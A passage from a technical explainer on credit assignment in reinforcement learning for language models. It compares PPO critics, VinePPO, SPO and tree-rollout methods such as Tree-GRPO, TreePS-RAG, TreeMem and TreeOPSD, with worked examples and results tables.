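Here aₜ is a token, sₜ is the text before it, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of change that makes the token more likely. The advantage A determines whether training raises or lowers each token's probability, and how strongly. PPO uses each batch of rollouts for several updates, so it limits how far those updates can move the policy. In VinePPO's experiments, training stopped pushing a token's probability once it had moved 20% in the intended direction.

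PPO needs the value network to estimate the advantages. The network usually starts as a copy of the policy with a new output layer that produces a single number. It learns to predict, at every token, the reward that the rollout eventually earned. A setting called λ controls how PPO turns these predictions into advantages. With only a final reward R and no discounting, the two extremes are:

- λ = 0: the predicted value after the token minus the predicted value before it.
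- λ = 1: the final reward R minus the predicted value before the token.

Errors in the value network can bias the gradient when λ = 0. Setting λ = 1 removes this bias, but each token's score then includes the randomness of everything that happened later. The table applies both settings to the failed five-step session from the first section, treating each step as one action and assuming a perfect value network.

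| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | GRPO's uniform score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the bug report | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2. Finds the function at fault | +0.05 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Makes the harmful change | −0.40 | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| 4. Runs one test | 0 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| 5. Submits the work | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.50 |

Even with perfect predictions, λ = 1 penalises the useful second step more than the last one. This averages out over many rollouts, but it makes each update noisier.

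Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best for their PPO baseline, while VinePPO uses the λ = 0 formula with sampled values. They attribute the difference in results to better value estimates, but the two methods also combine the values differently.

### How VinePPO works

One round of training has five stages:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems, and an answer check grades all 512.
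2. A simple rule cuts each solution into steps. In GSM8K, every line is a step. In MATH, the rule cuts at line breaks and at punctuation outside formulas, then divides steps of more than 100 characters at points such as equals signs.
3. At each boundary, the current policy receives the prompt and the solution so far, and completes it K times to estimate the state's value. The default is K = 9.
4. Each step's advantage is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. For the last step, the solution's actual reward takes the place of the value after it.
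5. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage, and PPO updates the policy in the usual way.

VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values. It doesn't train on them, because it has no credit estimates for the steps inside them.

### Why one continuation is enough for an unbiased gradient

With K = 1, every estimated value before the end is 0 or 1, so a step's estimated advantage can only be −1, 0 or +1. In the five-step example, finding the faulty function raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55. The estimated advantage of that step is +1 in 27.5% of cases, −1 in 22.5% and 0 in 50%. Individual estimates are very noisy, but they average to the correct value of +0.05.

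The gradient is also right on average. The estimate after the step has the correct mean, the step's action value, and errors in the estimate before the step cancel out. They cancel because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero at any state, even when multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on which token the policy picked.

This argument requires the continuations to come from the policy that wrote the solution, with the same sampling settings, length limit and verifier, and to be independent of the rest of that solution. Each boundary must also depend only on the text before it. The 100-character rule uses a little of the text after the boundary, so it meets this condition only approximately.

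PPO itself also departs from the argument. It rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also makes two passes through the 512 solutions in groups of 64, so it makes 16 updates from one set of value estimates. The last 15 updates therefore use estimates from an earlier version of the policy.

An unbiased gradient can still point in a poor direction in any one batch. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate how closely a batch's gradient points along the true one:

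expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical. B is the number of rollouts in the batch, ν is the method's noise scale, and c is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited rollouts, which is 1 for an unbiased method. GRPO's measured noise scale was about 4,000 on long episodes with a simulated running robot, so a batch of 512 rollouts would give a cosine of only about 0.34.

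Halving the noise scale has the same effect on the cosine as doubling the batch. Running more continuations per state lowers the noise scale by reducing errors in the values, but it doesn't reduce the noise that comes from sampling the solutions themselves.

### VinePPO's results

In experiments from 2024–25, Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on worked solutions, then trained each by reinforcement learning on either MATH or GSM8K. They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and three other methods that weight all of a solution's tokens equally. Every method trained on 64 solutions per problem. The researchers tuned the settings for PPO and used the same ones for VinePPO.

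VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH, the harder of the two. Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer steps. The timings below are for MATH.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average training step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Average training step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
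| Reduction in wall-clock time needed to match it | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the smaller model are not quite consistent. If VinePPO needs a ninth of the steps and each takes 4.75 times as long, it should be 1.9 times faster, not the reported 3.0. The same calculation for the 7B model gives 1.5, which matches the reported speedup.

The equal budget of 64 solutions per problem excludes VinePPO's auxiliary continuations, so VinePPO generated far more text than the other methods. The timing comparison accounts for this extra generation, but it compares VinePPO only with PPO, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would have matched VinePPO given the same training time.

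Kazemnejad and colleagues varied K with the smaller model. On both datasets, accuracy rose from K = 1 to K = 3 and again to K = 9. On MATH, more continuations made training faster overall because the better updates outweighed the slower steps. They did not test values above 9, so the best setting could be higher.

With the 7B model on MATH, VinePPO also learned faster at higher sampling temperatures, which make the policy's solutions more varied. PPO didn't benefit, and its training diverged at a temperature of 1.0. This is probably because PPO's value network has to generalise to unfamiliar solutions, a problem VinePPO avoids by estimating values from sampled continuations.

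### How accurate the value network was

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the value network against the same reference values used for VinePPO's estimates, each computed from 256 continuations. The share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65% during training, still below VinePPO's 70% to 90%. Unlike VinePPO's estimates, the network's predictions became less accurate towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the network had partly memorised the openings of solutions, which vary less than later steps.

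To test whether the network could rank alternatives, they then sampled five next steps from one state and checked whether the network gave the highest value to the step with the highest reference value. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network was close to that for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO picked the best step with high accuracy.

This network looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in reference values that its predictions capture. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. However, much of that variation may come from differences between problems. If half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a network that only recognises difficult problems will explain nearly all of the variance but be useless for comparing two steps in the same solution.

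### Steps with almost no advantage

Most steps had an advantage close to zero, so the ranking matters at only a few points in a solution. In one eight-step solution that finds the vertex of a parabola, only the two steps that complete the square had a non-zero advantage, at 0.2 and 0.5. In another example, the step where the model confuses a function's input with its output had an advantage of −0.6.

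A third example shows the noise in these estimates. While adding two fractions, the model writes a correct step with an advantage of −0.3, then another with +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues see neither a mistake nor an insight in either step. A single low value estimate for the state between the two steps would produce this pattern.

VinePPO leaves steps with zero advantage out of the update. Kazemnejad and colleagues think this is why it reached higher accuracy than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. But VinePPO still runs nine continuations at every step boundary, and at most boundaries they only show that the value has barely changed.

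### Segment Policy Optimization

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by measuring values at fewer points. Its method, SPO, looks for cutpoints, which are tokens the policy gave a probability below 0.9. A solution can only branch where the policy was unsure, so its value is unlikely to change much between cutpoints. The main version ends a segment after every five cutpoints and runs nine continuations from each boundary.

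SPO applies each segment's advantage only to the cutpoint tokens in it. In one example, the model should multiply 24, the number of maple trees, by $300, but it writes 600 × 300. The model gave the digit 6 a low probability, so that digit is a cutpoint and receives the negative advantage, while the routine words around it receive none. Masking the other tokens means the gradient estimate is no longer strictly unbiased, because whether a token counts depends on which token the policy sampled.

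Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K with and without the mask:

| Method | Trained on all tokens | Trained on cutpoint tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO, five cutpoints per segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

SPO leads ordinary GRPO by 11 percentage points, but by only 3.1 when both use the mask. The mask selects which tokens to train and requires no continuations, so token selection can provide much of the benefit without them, at least on easy problems with a small model. It may also explain some of VinePPO's lead over GRPO, since VinePPO leaves many tokens out of its updates too.

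The choice of segment still affected the results. Segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five, while segments of 100, which cover most of a solution, did much worse. Segments based on cutpoints also did better than segments based on line breaks, which VinePPO uses to divide GSM8K solutions. On GSM8K, SPO was more accurate than VinePPO and generated its samples faster, although the SPO paper took VinePPO's accuracy from the original VinePPO paper instead of rerunning the method. On MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, the two were about equally accurate, and SPO used far fewer segments.

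For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues use a variant, SPO-tree, that also trains on the branches. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. In tests with a 4,000-token limit, it solved 82.8% of MATH500, compared with 75.2% after GRPO and 74.0% before training. With a 32,000-token limit, the scores were 84.8%, 84.0% and 83.8%, so SPO-tree seems mainly to have taught the model to finish sooner. The GRPO baseline also trained without the mask, so part of the difference may come from the mask rather than from branching.

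### Learned critics since VinePPO

Newer studies confirm that ordinary value networks evaluate steps poorly, but also show that the networks can still be useful in training.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) describes an experiment in which a critic trained on a fixed policy's stored solutions ended up predicting values close to the group's average reward, which GRPO calculates without a critic. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar pattern when training Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO. Values estimated from continuations often changed sharply between neighbouring states, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. During training, the critic got better at distinguishing successful solutions from failed ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each solution.

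Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's training target. Every token in a solution has the same target, the final reward R. For predictions v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the average loss splits into two parts:

mean of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + mean of (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part penalises any variation within the solution. In the five-step example, the true values before the steps are 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.15, so their loss against the final reward of 0 is 0.170. A flat prediction of their mean, 0.37, has a lower loss of 0.137. The true values would still have the lowest average loss over enough different solutions, so this explains why critics learn slowly but doesn't prove that they cannot learn.

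To fix this, they train the critic on only three widely spaced states per solution. This reduced the critic's error, measured after removing each solution's average, by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points in the solution, and the trained policies also improved.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a PPO critic correctly predicts whether the value rises or falls between two points in a solution. It was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. Many true changes are close to zero, so the sign of their sampled estimates is mostly chance. But in a separate test limited to changes larger than the sampling noise, ordinary critics were right only about 51% of the time.

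Their alternative critic adds up a number for each token to get the log-odds of success. In mathematical reasoning, policies trained with it scored 7.0 points higher than PPO on a model of 4 billion parameters and 8.4 points higher on one of 8 billion. Yet the critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 54% of the time in the same filtered test. Such a small improvement in judging steps seems unlikely to account for the whole gain.

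A critic can help without ranking steps well, because even a rough estimate of the chance of success makes the gradient less noisy. In Wei and colleagues' robot-control tasks, PPO did almost equally well with λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and with a setting that relied slightly more on the critic's predictions. Reducing noise matters most when rollouts are scarce. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks with up to 64 turns, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 rollouts per update, and the two tied with 2,048. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the GPU time.

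The critics in those runs had two advantages over the critic that VinePPO beat. They trained for 250 updates before the policy began training, and they had access to the grading tests and the target state, which the policy did not. Wei and colleagues ran each agent setting only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Long solutions cause a separate problem because the final reward fades with distance. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, its weight is only 0.6% for a token 100 tokens before the end. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) addresses this by pretraining the critic and using λ = 1 for its targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy. The survey reports that this made PPO more stable on long competition problems, and that a successor, VAPO, outperformed critic-free methods. VinePPO's PPO baseline avoided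 the fading reward because it already used λ = 1, but PPO with a pretrained critic is a stronger baseline than the one VinePPO was compared with.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several such fixes and, using only one solution per problem, reports results equal to or better than those of group-based training. It covers only mathematics and rubric-based rewards, and its comparisons leave out the compute for training the critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. This critic ranked states more reliably and led to better policies than ordinary critics or methods without a critic.

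VinePPO itself has been tested only at small scale, with solutions of at most 1,024 tokens, and the computation it needs rises quickly with solution length. If steps stay the same size, doubling a solution's length doubles both the number of boundaries and the average length of a continuation, so the continuations contain about four times as many tokens in total. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) calls this much computation prohibitive for modern long reasoning, and Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their long-reasoning comparison for the same reason.

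*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) applied VinePPO's released code, with K = 3, to training that starts without rewards. Branching helps little there, because if every continuation fails, every estimated value is 0 and no step receives credit.

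## Training on every branch of a rollout tree

VinePPO uses continuations only to estimate values, but each one is also a graded sample of the policy's behaviour, so the policy can learn from it directly. Rollouts that share a beginning form a tree, with the prompt as the root, a turn at each node and a graded result at each leaf. Tree methods train the policy on these branches and use the same results to assign credit to each turn.

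### Averaging results upward

The simplest value for a node, V(n), is the mean result of all the leaves below it, which is the usual Monte Carlo estimate for the state after the node's turn. Each leaf contributes to the value of every node above it, so no separate continuations are needed to estimate the values of early turns.

Suppose an agent answers a question by searching twice and then writing an answer. Six invented rollouts begin with two different first searches, A and B:

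- After search A, the agent makes search A1 or search A2. One right answer and one wrong answer follow A1, and one right answer follows A2.
- After search B, the agent makes search B1, and the three answers that follow are all wrong.

Two of the six answers are right, so the root's value is 0.33. The table compares each node with the mean of its sibling group (including the node itself), with its parent, and with the whole tree.

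| Node | Leaves | Value | Minus sibling mean | Minus parent | Minus whole-tree mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| A1 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| A2 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| Right answer after A1 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| Wrong answer after A1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Right answer after A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.67 |
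| B | 3 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| B1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Each answer after B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

The choice of comparison can change the sign of the credit. Search A1 did worse than its only alternative but better than the average rollout, so it gets negative credit in two columns and positive credit in the last.

The sibling mean and the parent's value differ when siblings have different numbers of leaves. A's value of 0.67 counts A1's results twice as heavily as A2's, while the sibling mean of 0.75 weights the two searches equally.

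Comparing a turn with its siblings or parent separates its effect from that of earlier turns, but gives it no credit if it had no alternative, which is why search B1 and the answer after A2 both get zero. Comparing with the whole tree gives every node here a score, but part of that score reflects earlier turns. B1 gets −0.33 even though search B may already have made the question unanswerable.

### How Tree-GRPO samples and scores rollouts

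Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied GRPO to such trees. In their method, Tree-GRPO, a node is a complete turn: the model's thought, its action and the observation that the tool returns. Classic tree search grows a tree one decision at a time, which leaves an inference engine waiting between decisions. Tree-GRPO starts from complete rollouts instead:

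1. The policy writes M independent rollouts for a prompt. Each becomes the trunk of a separate tree.
2. The algorithm picks N random turns in each tree, excluding final answers.
3. The policy writes a new continuation from each of these turns to the end of the task, which adds a branch.
4. The algorithm can repeat the previous two stages, for L rounds in total. Most experiments used one round because rounds have to run one after another.

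This gives M(LN + 1) rollouts. If a complete rollout costs B in tokens or tool calls, a branch from a random turn costs about B/2, so the expected cost is:

cost = M × B × (1 + LN/2)

The paper's printed formula omits M from the second term, but the budgets in its experiments match this version. The default setting, with M = 2, N = 2 and L = 1, gives six rollouts within the budget of four. The worked example has this shape, with A and B as the first turns of two trees.

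Each rollout gets the sum of two GRPO scores. One compares it with rollouts from its own tree, and the other compares it with all rollouts for the prompt:

score = (R − tree mean) / tree standard deviation + (R − overall mean) / overall standard deviation

Tree-GRPO gives every token in a rollout this same score and never calculates a separate value for each turn. Turns still get different credit because a shared turn appears in several rollouts, and those rollouts' scores add up. Sullivan and Koller described the same effect for rollouts that overlap by accident.

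In the worked example, each rollout's score is the sum of a comparison within its tree and a comparison with all rollouts. A right answer in tree A scores 0.71 + 1.41 = +2.12, and the wrong one scores −1.41 − 0.71 = −2.12. Search A1 appears in one right rollout and one wrong one, so its total is zero, while A2's total is +2.12. All three rollouts in tree B fail, so their within-tree scores are zero and each scores −0.71 from the comparison with all rollouts.

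Within-tree scores sum to zero across a tree, so if the rollouts have equal lengths, the scores cancel on the opening turn, which all the tree's rollouts share. The between-tree score has to supply the credit for that turn, and the within-tree score distinguishes between later turns. Ji and colleagues also show that, with only two possible outcomes, the gradient of the within-tree term has the same form as that of a method that learns from preference pairs.

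### Tree-GRPO at a fixed budget

The main experiments used questions that require several searches, such as who owns the record label of a given song's performer. The agent could search a local copy of Wikipedia up to three times. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA and tested it on four datasets of such questions, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

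| Budget per prompt, in complete rollouts | GRPO | Tree-GRPO | Trees (M) and branches per tree (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% | 2 and 2 |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% | 2 and 6 |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% | 4 and 5 |

Tree-GRPO with a budget of four rollouts did better than GRPO with sixteen. The largest gain came with a budget of two, where models trained with GRPO had difficulty learning to search more than once. On questions that need only one search, the advantage shrank from 3.2 points at a budget of two to at most 0.5 at sixteen. Rollouts on these questions usually have only two turns, so there is little credit to divide between steps.

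GRPO's score fell slightly when its budget doubled from four to eight, so differences of a point or so may be noise. Bamboogle makes up a quarter of the four-dataset average but has only 125 questions. At a budget of four, eight Bamboogle questions account for 1.6 of Tree-GRPO's 5.0-point lead.

The gains varied with the model. With a budget of four, Tree-GRPO beat GRPO by 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10.1 for Llama3.2-3B, 1.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-14B. For the 14B model, Tree-GRPO beat GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates using whole-sequence probabilities, by only 1.1 points.

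In tests on the live web, the 14B model's score rose from 16.4 to 21.0 on 103 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, but only from 2.4 to 2.6 on the much harder BrowseComp. The researchers had only about 2,200 training questions for this setting.

Some of Tree-GRPO's benefit comes from having more rollouts, and some from the additional comparison. Ji and colleagues separated the two by training with one part of the score at a time:

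| Score used for training | Budget 4 (M = 2, N = 2) | Budget 8 (M = 2, N = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, independent rollouts | 31.8% | 31.4% |
| Trees, between-tree score only | 33.8% | 33.4% |
| Trees, within-tree score only | Training collapsed | 34.6% |
| Trees, both scores | 36.8% | 36.4% |

At both budgets, trees with the ordinary group score added 2.0 points, and the within-tree score added another 3.0. Ji and colleagues attribute the collapse to unreliable averages in trees with only three leaves. The within-tree score also gives almost no direction for the opening turn, which may have contributed to the collapse.

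The unit of branching also affected accuracy. When branches could start at any token the model had written, including in the middle of a search query, accuracy at a budget of four fell to 22.2%, well below GRPO's.

### Leaves with a common prefix

Rollouts from the same tree are not independent samples of how well the policy handles the prompt, because a good or bad opening affects them all. If s is the last state they share, the correlation between two of their results is:

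ρ = Var(V(s)) / Var(R)

The mean of n such results is as precise as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the first turn is equally likely to lead to a state with value 0.90 or 0.10. The correlation is then 0.64, and a tree with three leaves is as precise as 1.3 independent rollouts. Two trees are as precise as 2.6, which is fewer than the four independent rollouts the same budget allows. If the two state values are 0.55 and 0.45, the correlation is only 0.01, and two trees are as precise as 5.9 independent rollouts. Branches that start later share more of the trajectory, and their results are more correlated.

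This dependence makes the estimate for the prompt less precise but doesn't harm the estimate for s, because continuations sampled independently from s give independent samples of V(s).

Another problem is that training on every branch repeats the shared turns. Six independent rollouts contain six samples of the first turn, while Tree-GRPO's default has two samples that each appear three times. If the choice of branch points doesn't depend on the results, this repetition doesn't bias the average update, but it makes each update depend heavily on a few early turns. Tree-GRPO applies no separate correction for the repetition.

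### Values for search steps in TreePS-RAG

*TREEPS-RAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates a value for every node and reduces the weight of shared nodes. It trains agents that answer questions by searching a document collection. The tree grows one level at a time, with a target of N new nodes per level.

With N = 8, the policy first writes eight alternative opening steps. Any step that gives an answer becomes a leaf. The method keeps up to two of the searches and samples four next steps from each. It continues this way for up to four levels, dividing each level's eight samples among the surviving nodes.

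The method decides which searches to keep by comparing the passages they retrieved. The similarity of two searches is the number of passages that both retrieved divided by the number of distinct passages that at least one of them retrieved. If each returns three passages and two are the same, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The method groups similar searches under the same parent and keeps one from each group.

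Each node's value is the mean result of its leaves, and its advantage combines the comparisons with the root and the parent:

A(n) = [(V(n) − V(root)) + (V(n) − V(parent))] / √(number of leaves below n)

Every token the model wrote in that step gets this advantage. In the worked example, A1 gets zero because its +0.17 relative to the root cancels its −0.17 relative to its parent. A2 gets +1.00, and A gets 0.67/√3 = +0.38 each time it appears.

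Dividing by the square root of a node's leaf count partly corrects for repetition. If training uses every rollout, a node with n leaves appears n times, so its total weight is n/√n = √n. A search with nine leaves counts three times as much as one with a single leaf, instead of nine times.

Leaf averages have another problem in this design, because the number of leaves depends on what the agent does. Suppose six of eight opening steps answer immediately and two search. If all four continuations from each search then answer, the searches account for eight of the 14 leaves, although the policy searched only a quarter of the time. If immediate answers are right 50% of the time and searches lead to a right answer 90% of the time, the policy's true success rate is 60%, but the expected leaf average at the root is 73%, so answering immediately looks worse than it is. Keeping dissimilar searches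 also changes the average, because it gives unusual queries more weight than the policy does.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 12,000 questions and tested them on seven datasets. TreePS-RAG averaged 48.7% with the 8B model, compared with 47.0% for GRPO, and 49.1% with the 4B model, compared with 47.7%. The paper reports larger leads with Qwen2.5, but those comparisons use other groups' published results from different training setups.

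They also removed parts of the method with the 4B model:

| Training method | Average over seven datasets |
|---|---|
| GRPO, independent rollouts | 47.7% |
| Complete TreePS-RAG | 49.1% |
| Tree sampling with GRPO's score | 46.7% |
| Tree sampling with GRPO's score, searches kept at random | 45.8% |

Tree sampling alone did slightly worse than GRPO in TreePS-RAG, although it helped in Tree-GRPO. A likely reason is that Tree-GRPO trained on 1.5 times as many rollouts as its baseline, while TreePS-RAG trained on only eight from each tree, the same number as GRPO. Without additional rollouts, shared prefixes reduce variety, and the step values have to compensate for that loss. The step values added 2.3 points, of which eight Bamboogle questions contributed 0.9.

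A larger tree with the same eight training rollouts raised the average by only 0.5 points. The claim that TreePS-RAG uses about as much compute as eight independent rollouts is most accurate when most rollouts run to the maximum depth. Independent rollouts stop when they answer, but the tree fills each new level with about eight steps as long as one search is unfinished.

### Credit for a sequence of memory agents

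The nodes of a tree can also belong to different agents. In *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a system that answers questions about long conversation histories. A builder extracts facts from the history, a summariser condenses them, and a responder retrieves what it needs and answers.

Their method, TreeMem, samples G sets of facts, J summaries of each set and K answers for each summary. Credit then moves up through the agents:

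- The responder gets the result of its answer.
- The summariser gets the mean result of the K answers that used its summary.
- The builder gets the mean of all J × K answers that depended on its facts, with a penalty for long output. The paper's formula prints the length term with a plus sign, although the text describes a penalty.

TreeMem then draws one complete path at random from each builder output and trains on those G paths. No action appears twice, so none gets too much weight. But most branches are used only for measurement. With four summaries per builder output and four answers per summary, the policy trains on one answer in 16.

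TreeMem scores each agent by comparing its credits across the G paths, so the summariser's outputs are compared with summaries of different facts. Suppose one set of facts leads to summaries with values of 0.9 and 0.7, and a poorer set leads to summaries with values of 0.4 and 0.2. If TreeMem draws the 0.7 and 0.4 summaries, it rewards the worse summary of the good facts and penalises the better summary of the poor facts. Such errors largely average out over many updates, but they add noise that comparing sibling summaries would avoid.

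Mao and colleagues tested TreeMem on PersonaMem, a set of about 6,000 multiple-choice questions about conversations of 32,000 to 1 million tokens. The builder and summariser were 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and the responder was a 7-billion-parameter one. Each result is an average over at least three runs.

| Training signal | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
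| Final result for every agent | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Final result plus hand-designed rewards for each agent | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| TreeMem | 69% | 75% | 71% |
| TreeMem, but final result for the builder | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| TreeMem, but final result for the summariser | 67% | 62% | 61% |

TreeMem scored 9 to 11 points higher than giving every agent the final result as its reward with Qwen models, and 3 to 9 points higher with Llama models. With Qwen, removing branch-based credit from either the builder or the summariser eliminated nearly all of the gain on the two longer histories. With Llama, removing it from the summariser lowered the score by only 2 to 3 points, so it is still unclear how much each agent depends on it.

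### Posterior distillation: a target for each turn

The methods so far use branch results to decide how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each turn. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang et al., October 2026) introduced TreeOPSD, which also limits how far that probability should move. Distillation usually trains a model to match a stronger model's probabilities, but TreeOPSD's "teacher" is a target calculated from the tree's own results.

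TreeOPSD samples trees in the same way as Tree-GRPO, with M = 4 and N = 2, which gives 12 rollouts for the cost of eight. It then calculates an update for each turn:

1. It gives each of the K rollouts for the prompt its ordinary GRPO score.
2. It averages these scores upward to give each turn a credit V. When it averages several next turns, it weights each by the probability the policy gave it.
3. It sets a target q = 1/2 + V/τ, where τ = (K − 1)/(ρ√K). The setting ρ is 0.25 by default, which keeps q between 0.25 and 0.75.
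4. During training, it measures how far the policy has moved. The ratio r is the geometric mean, over the turn's tokens, of the new probability divided by the old one. The policy's position is p = r/(1 + r).
5. It updates the turn with strength τ(q − p).

Before any update, r is 1 and p is 1/2, so the strength is V, the same as in an ordinary policy gradient on the tree. With 12 rollouts, τ is 12.7. A turn with a credit of +1 has a target of q = 0.58, which corresponds to a 37% increase in its average token probability. When that probability has risen by 20%, the strength is down to 0.42, and it turns negative once the increase exceeds 37%.

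Each tree is used in only one of the successive updates from a batch, so any change in its token probabilities before that update comes from training on other prompts. If that change is small, so is the correction: a 2% increase in token probability reduces the strength only from 1 to 0.94. Some targets are also unreachable, because a turn's average token probability cannot rise by 37% if it is already 0.80.

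TreeOPSD counts each turn once, however many rollouts share it, which removes the repetition completely. Its probability weights are more questionable, because the policy already samples likely turns more often and weighting by probability counts the same preference twice. If the policy chooses one search 80% of the time and another 20%, weighting two samples this way gives the common search 90% of the weight on average. The distortion grows with turn length. Two 200-token turns with average token probabilities of 0.75 and 0.72 differ in total probability by a factor of about 3,500, so under the formula as written, the less likely turn would have almost no influence on the average.

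Zou and colleagues compared TreeOPSD with a control that uses the same trees and credits but keeps the update strength fixed at V. The Deep Research average covers four benchmarks that require long web or document searches.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, multi-hop questions | Qwen3-4B, Deep Research | Qwen3-30B-A3B, multi-hop questions | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.37% | 12.18% | 44.80% | 16.23% |
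| Same trees, fixed strength | 43.40% | 13.07% | 45.05% | 17.59% |
| TreeOPSD | 44.13% | 15.45% | 45.93% | 21.20% |

Tree credit alone made almost no difference on the multi-hop questions, whereas Tree-GRPO gained 5.0 points with an older 3B model. On Deep Research, tree credit added about one point, and the target added another 2.4 to 3.6. As the paper describes it, the control doesn't limit how far an update can move the policy, so we can't tell how much of the target's gain PPO's usual limit would have provided.

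The target was useful only with branching. When the 4B model was trained on eight independent rollouts with no branches, TreeOPSD scored 11.28% on Deep Research, slightly below GRPO. Some of the individual benchmarks are small. The GAIA scores are consistent with a set of 103 questions, which would mean TreeOPSD beat the control by two questions with each model.

### Only children, ties and opposite updates

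Comparing siblings gives no credit when a node has only one child or when the siblings have identical results. This happens often in trees with few leaves. If the first turn leads to a state with a value of either 0.90 or 0.10, the three leaves in a default Tree-GRPO tree all have the same result 73% of the time, even if they branch immediately after that turn. With seven leaves, this happens 48% of the time.

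The methods avoid losing all credit by comparing results across a larger group. The table shows three of them applied to the worked example, assuming that all six rollouts have equal length and are used for training and, for TreeOPSD, that the searches are equally likely. Each method has its own scale, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Turn | Tree-GRPO, total over all rollouts | TreePS-RAG, total over all rollouts | TreeOPSD, one occurrence |
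|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.12 | +1.15 | +0.81 |
| A1 | 0 | 0 | +0.32 |
| A2 | +2.12 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| B | −2.12 | −1.15 | −0.65 |
| B1 | −2.12 | −0.58 | −0.65 |

B1 has no sibling, but every method penalises it because its answers were worse than those in the rest of the group. Tree-GRPO and TreeOPSD penalise B and B1 equally, since the results do not distinguish them. TreePS-RAG's comparison with the parent penalises B1 half as much as B, but this follows from the formula, not from evidence that B1 was a better choice.

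A1 shows a disagreement about what credit should mean. TreeOPSD reinforces both searches after A because both did better than the average rollout. Zou and colleagues argue that comparing siblings would push two useful turns in opposite directions. Sibling comparison also gave lower accuracy in their test on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. But reinforcing both searches lowers the probability of searches the policy didn't sample, which may be just as good. Over many samples these effects should largely cancel, so the usual argument for comparing with the parent is that it makes updates less noisy. Zou and colleagues' test used one model on one benchmark, so it is limited evidence against comparing with the parent.

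Comparing rollouts doesn't help when every rollout for a prompt has the same result. Tree-GRPO, TreePS-RAG and TreeOPSD then give every turn zero credit, and TreeMem can distinguish between builder outputs only by their length. For a task with a 5% success rate, eight independent rollouts all fail 66% of the time. Twelve independent rollouts would all fail 54% of the time, but 12 leaves from four trees all fail more often because leaves of the same tree share early turns.

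## Turning sibling branches into preference pairs

The tree methods scale each update using the results of sibling branches, while preference learning uses only which sibling did better. A step-level preference pair consists of a shared prefix, a preferred next step and a rejected next step. An experimenter runs continuations from each step and prefers the step whose continuations succeed more often.

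### The DPO loss on a shared prefix

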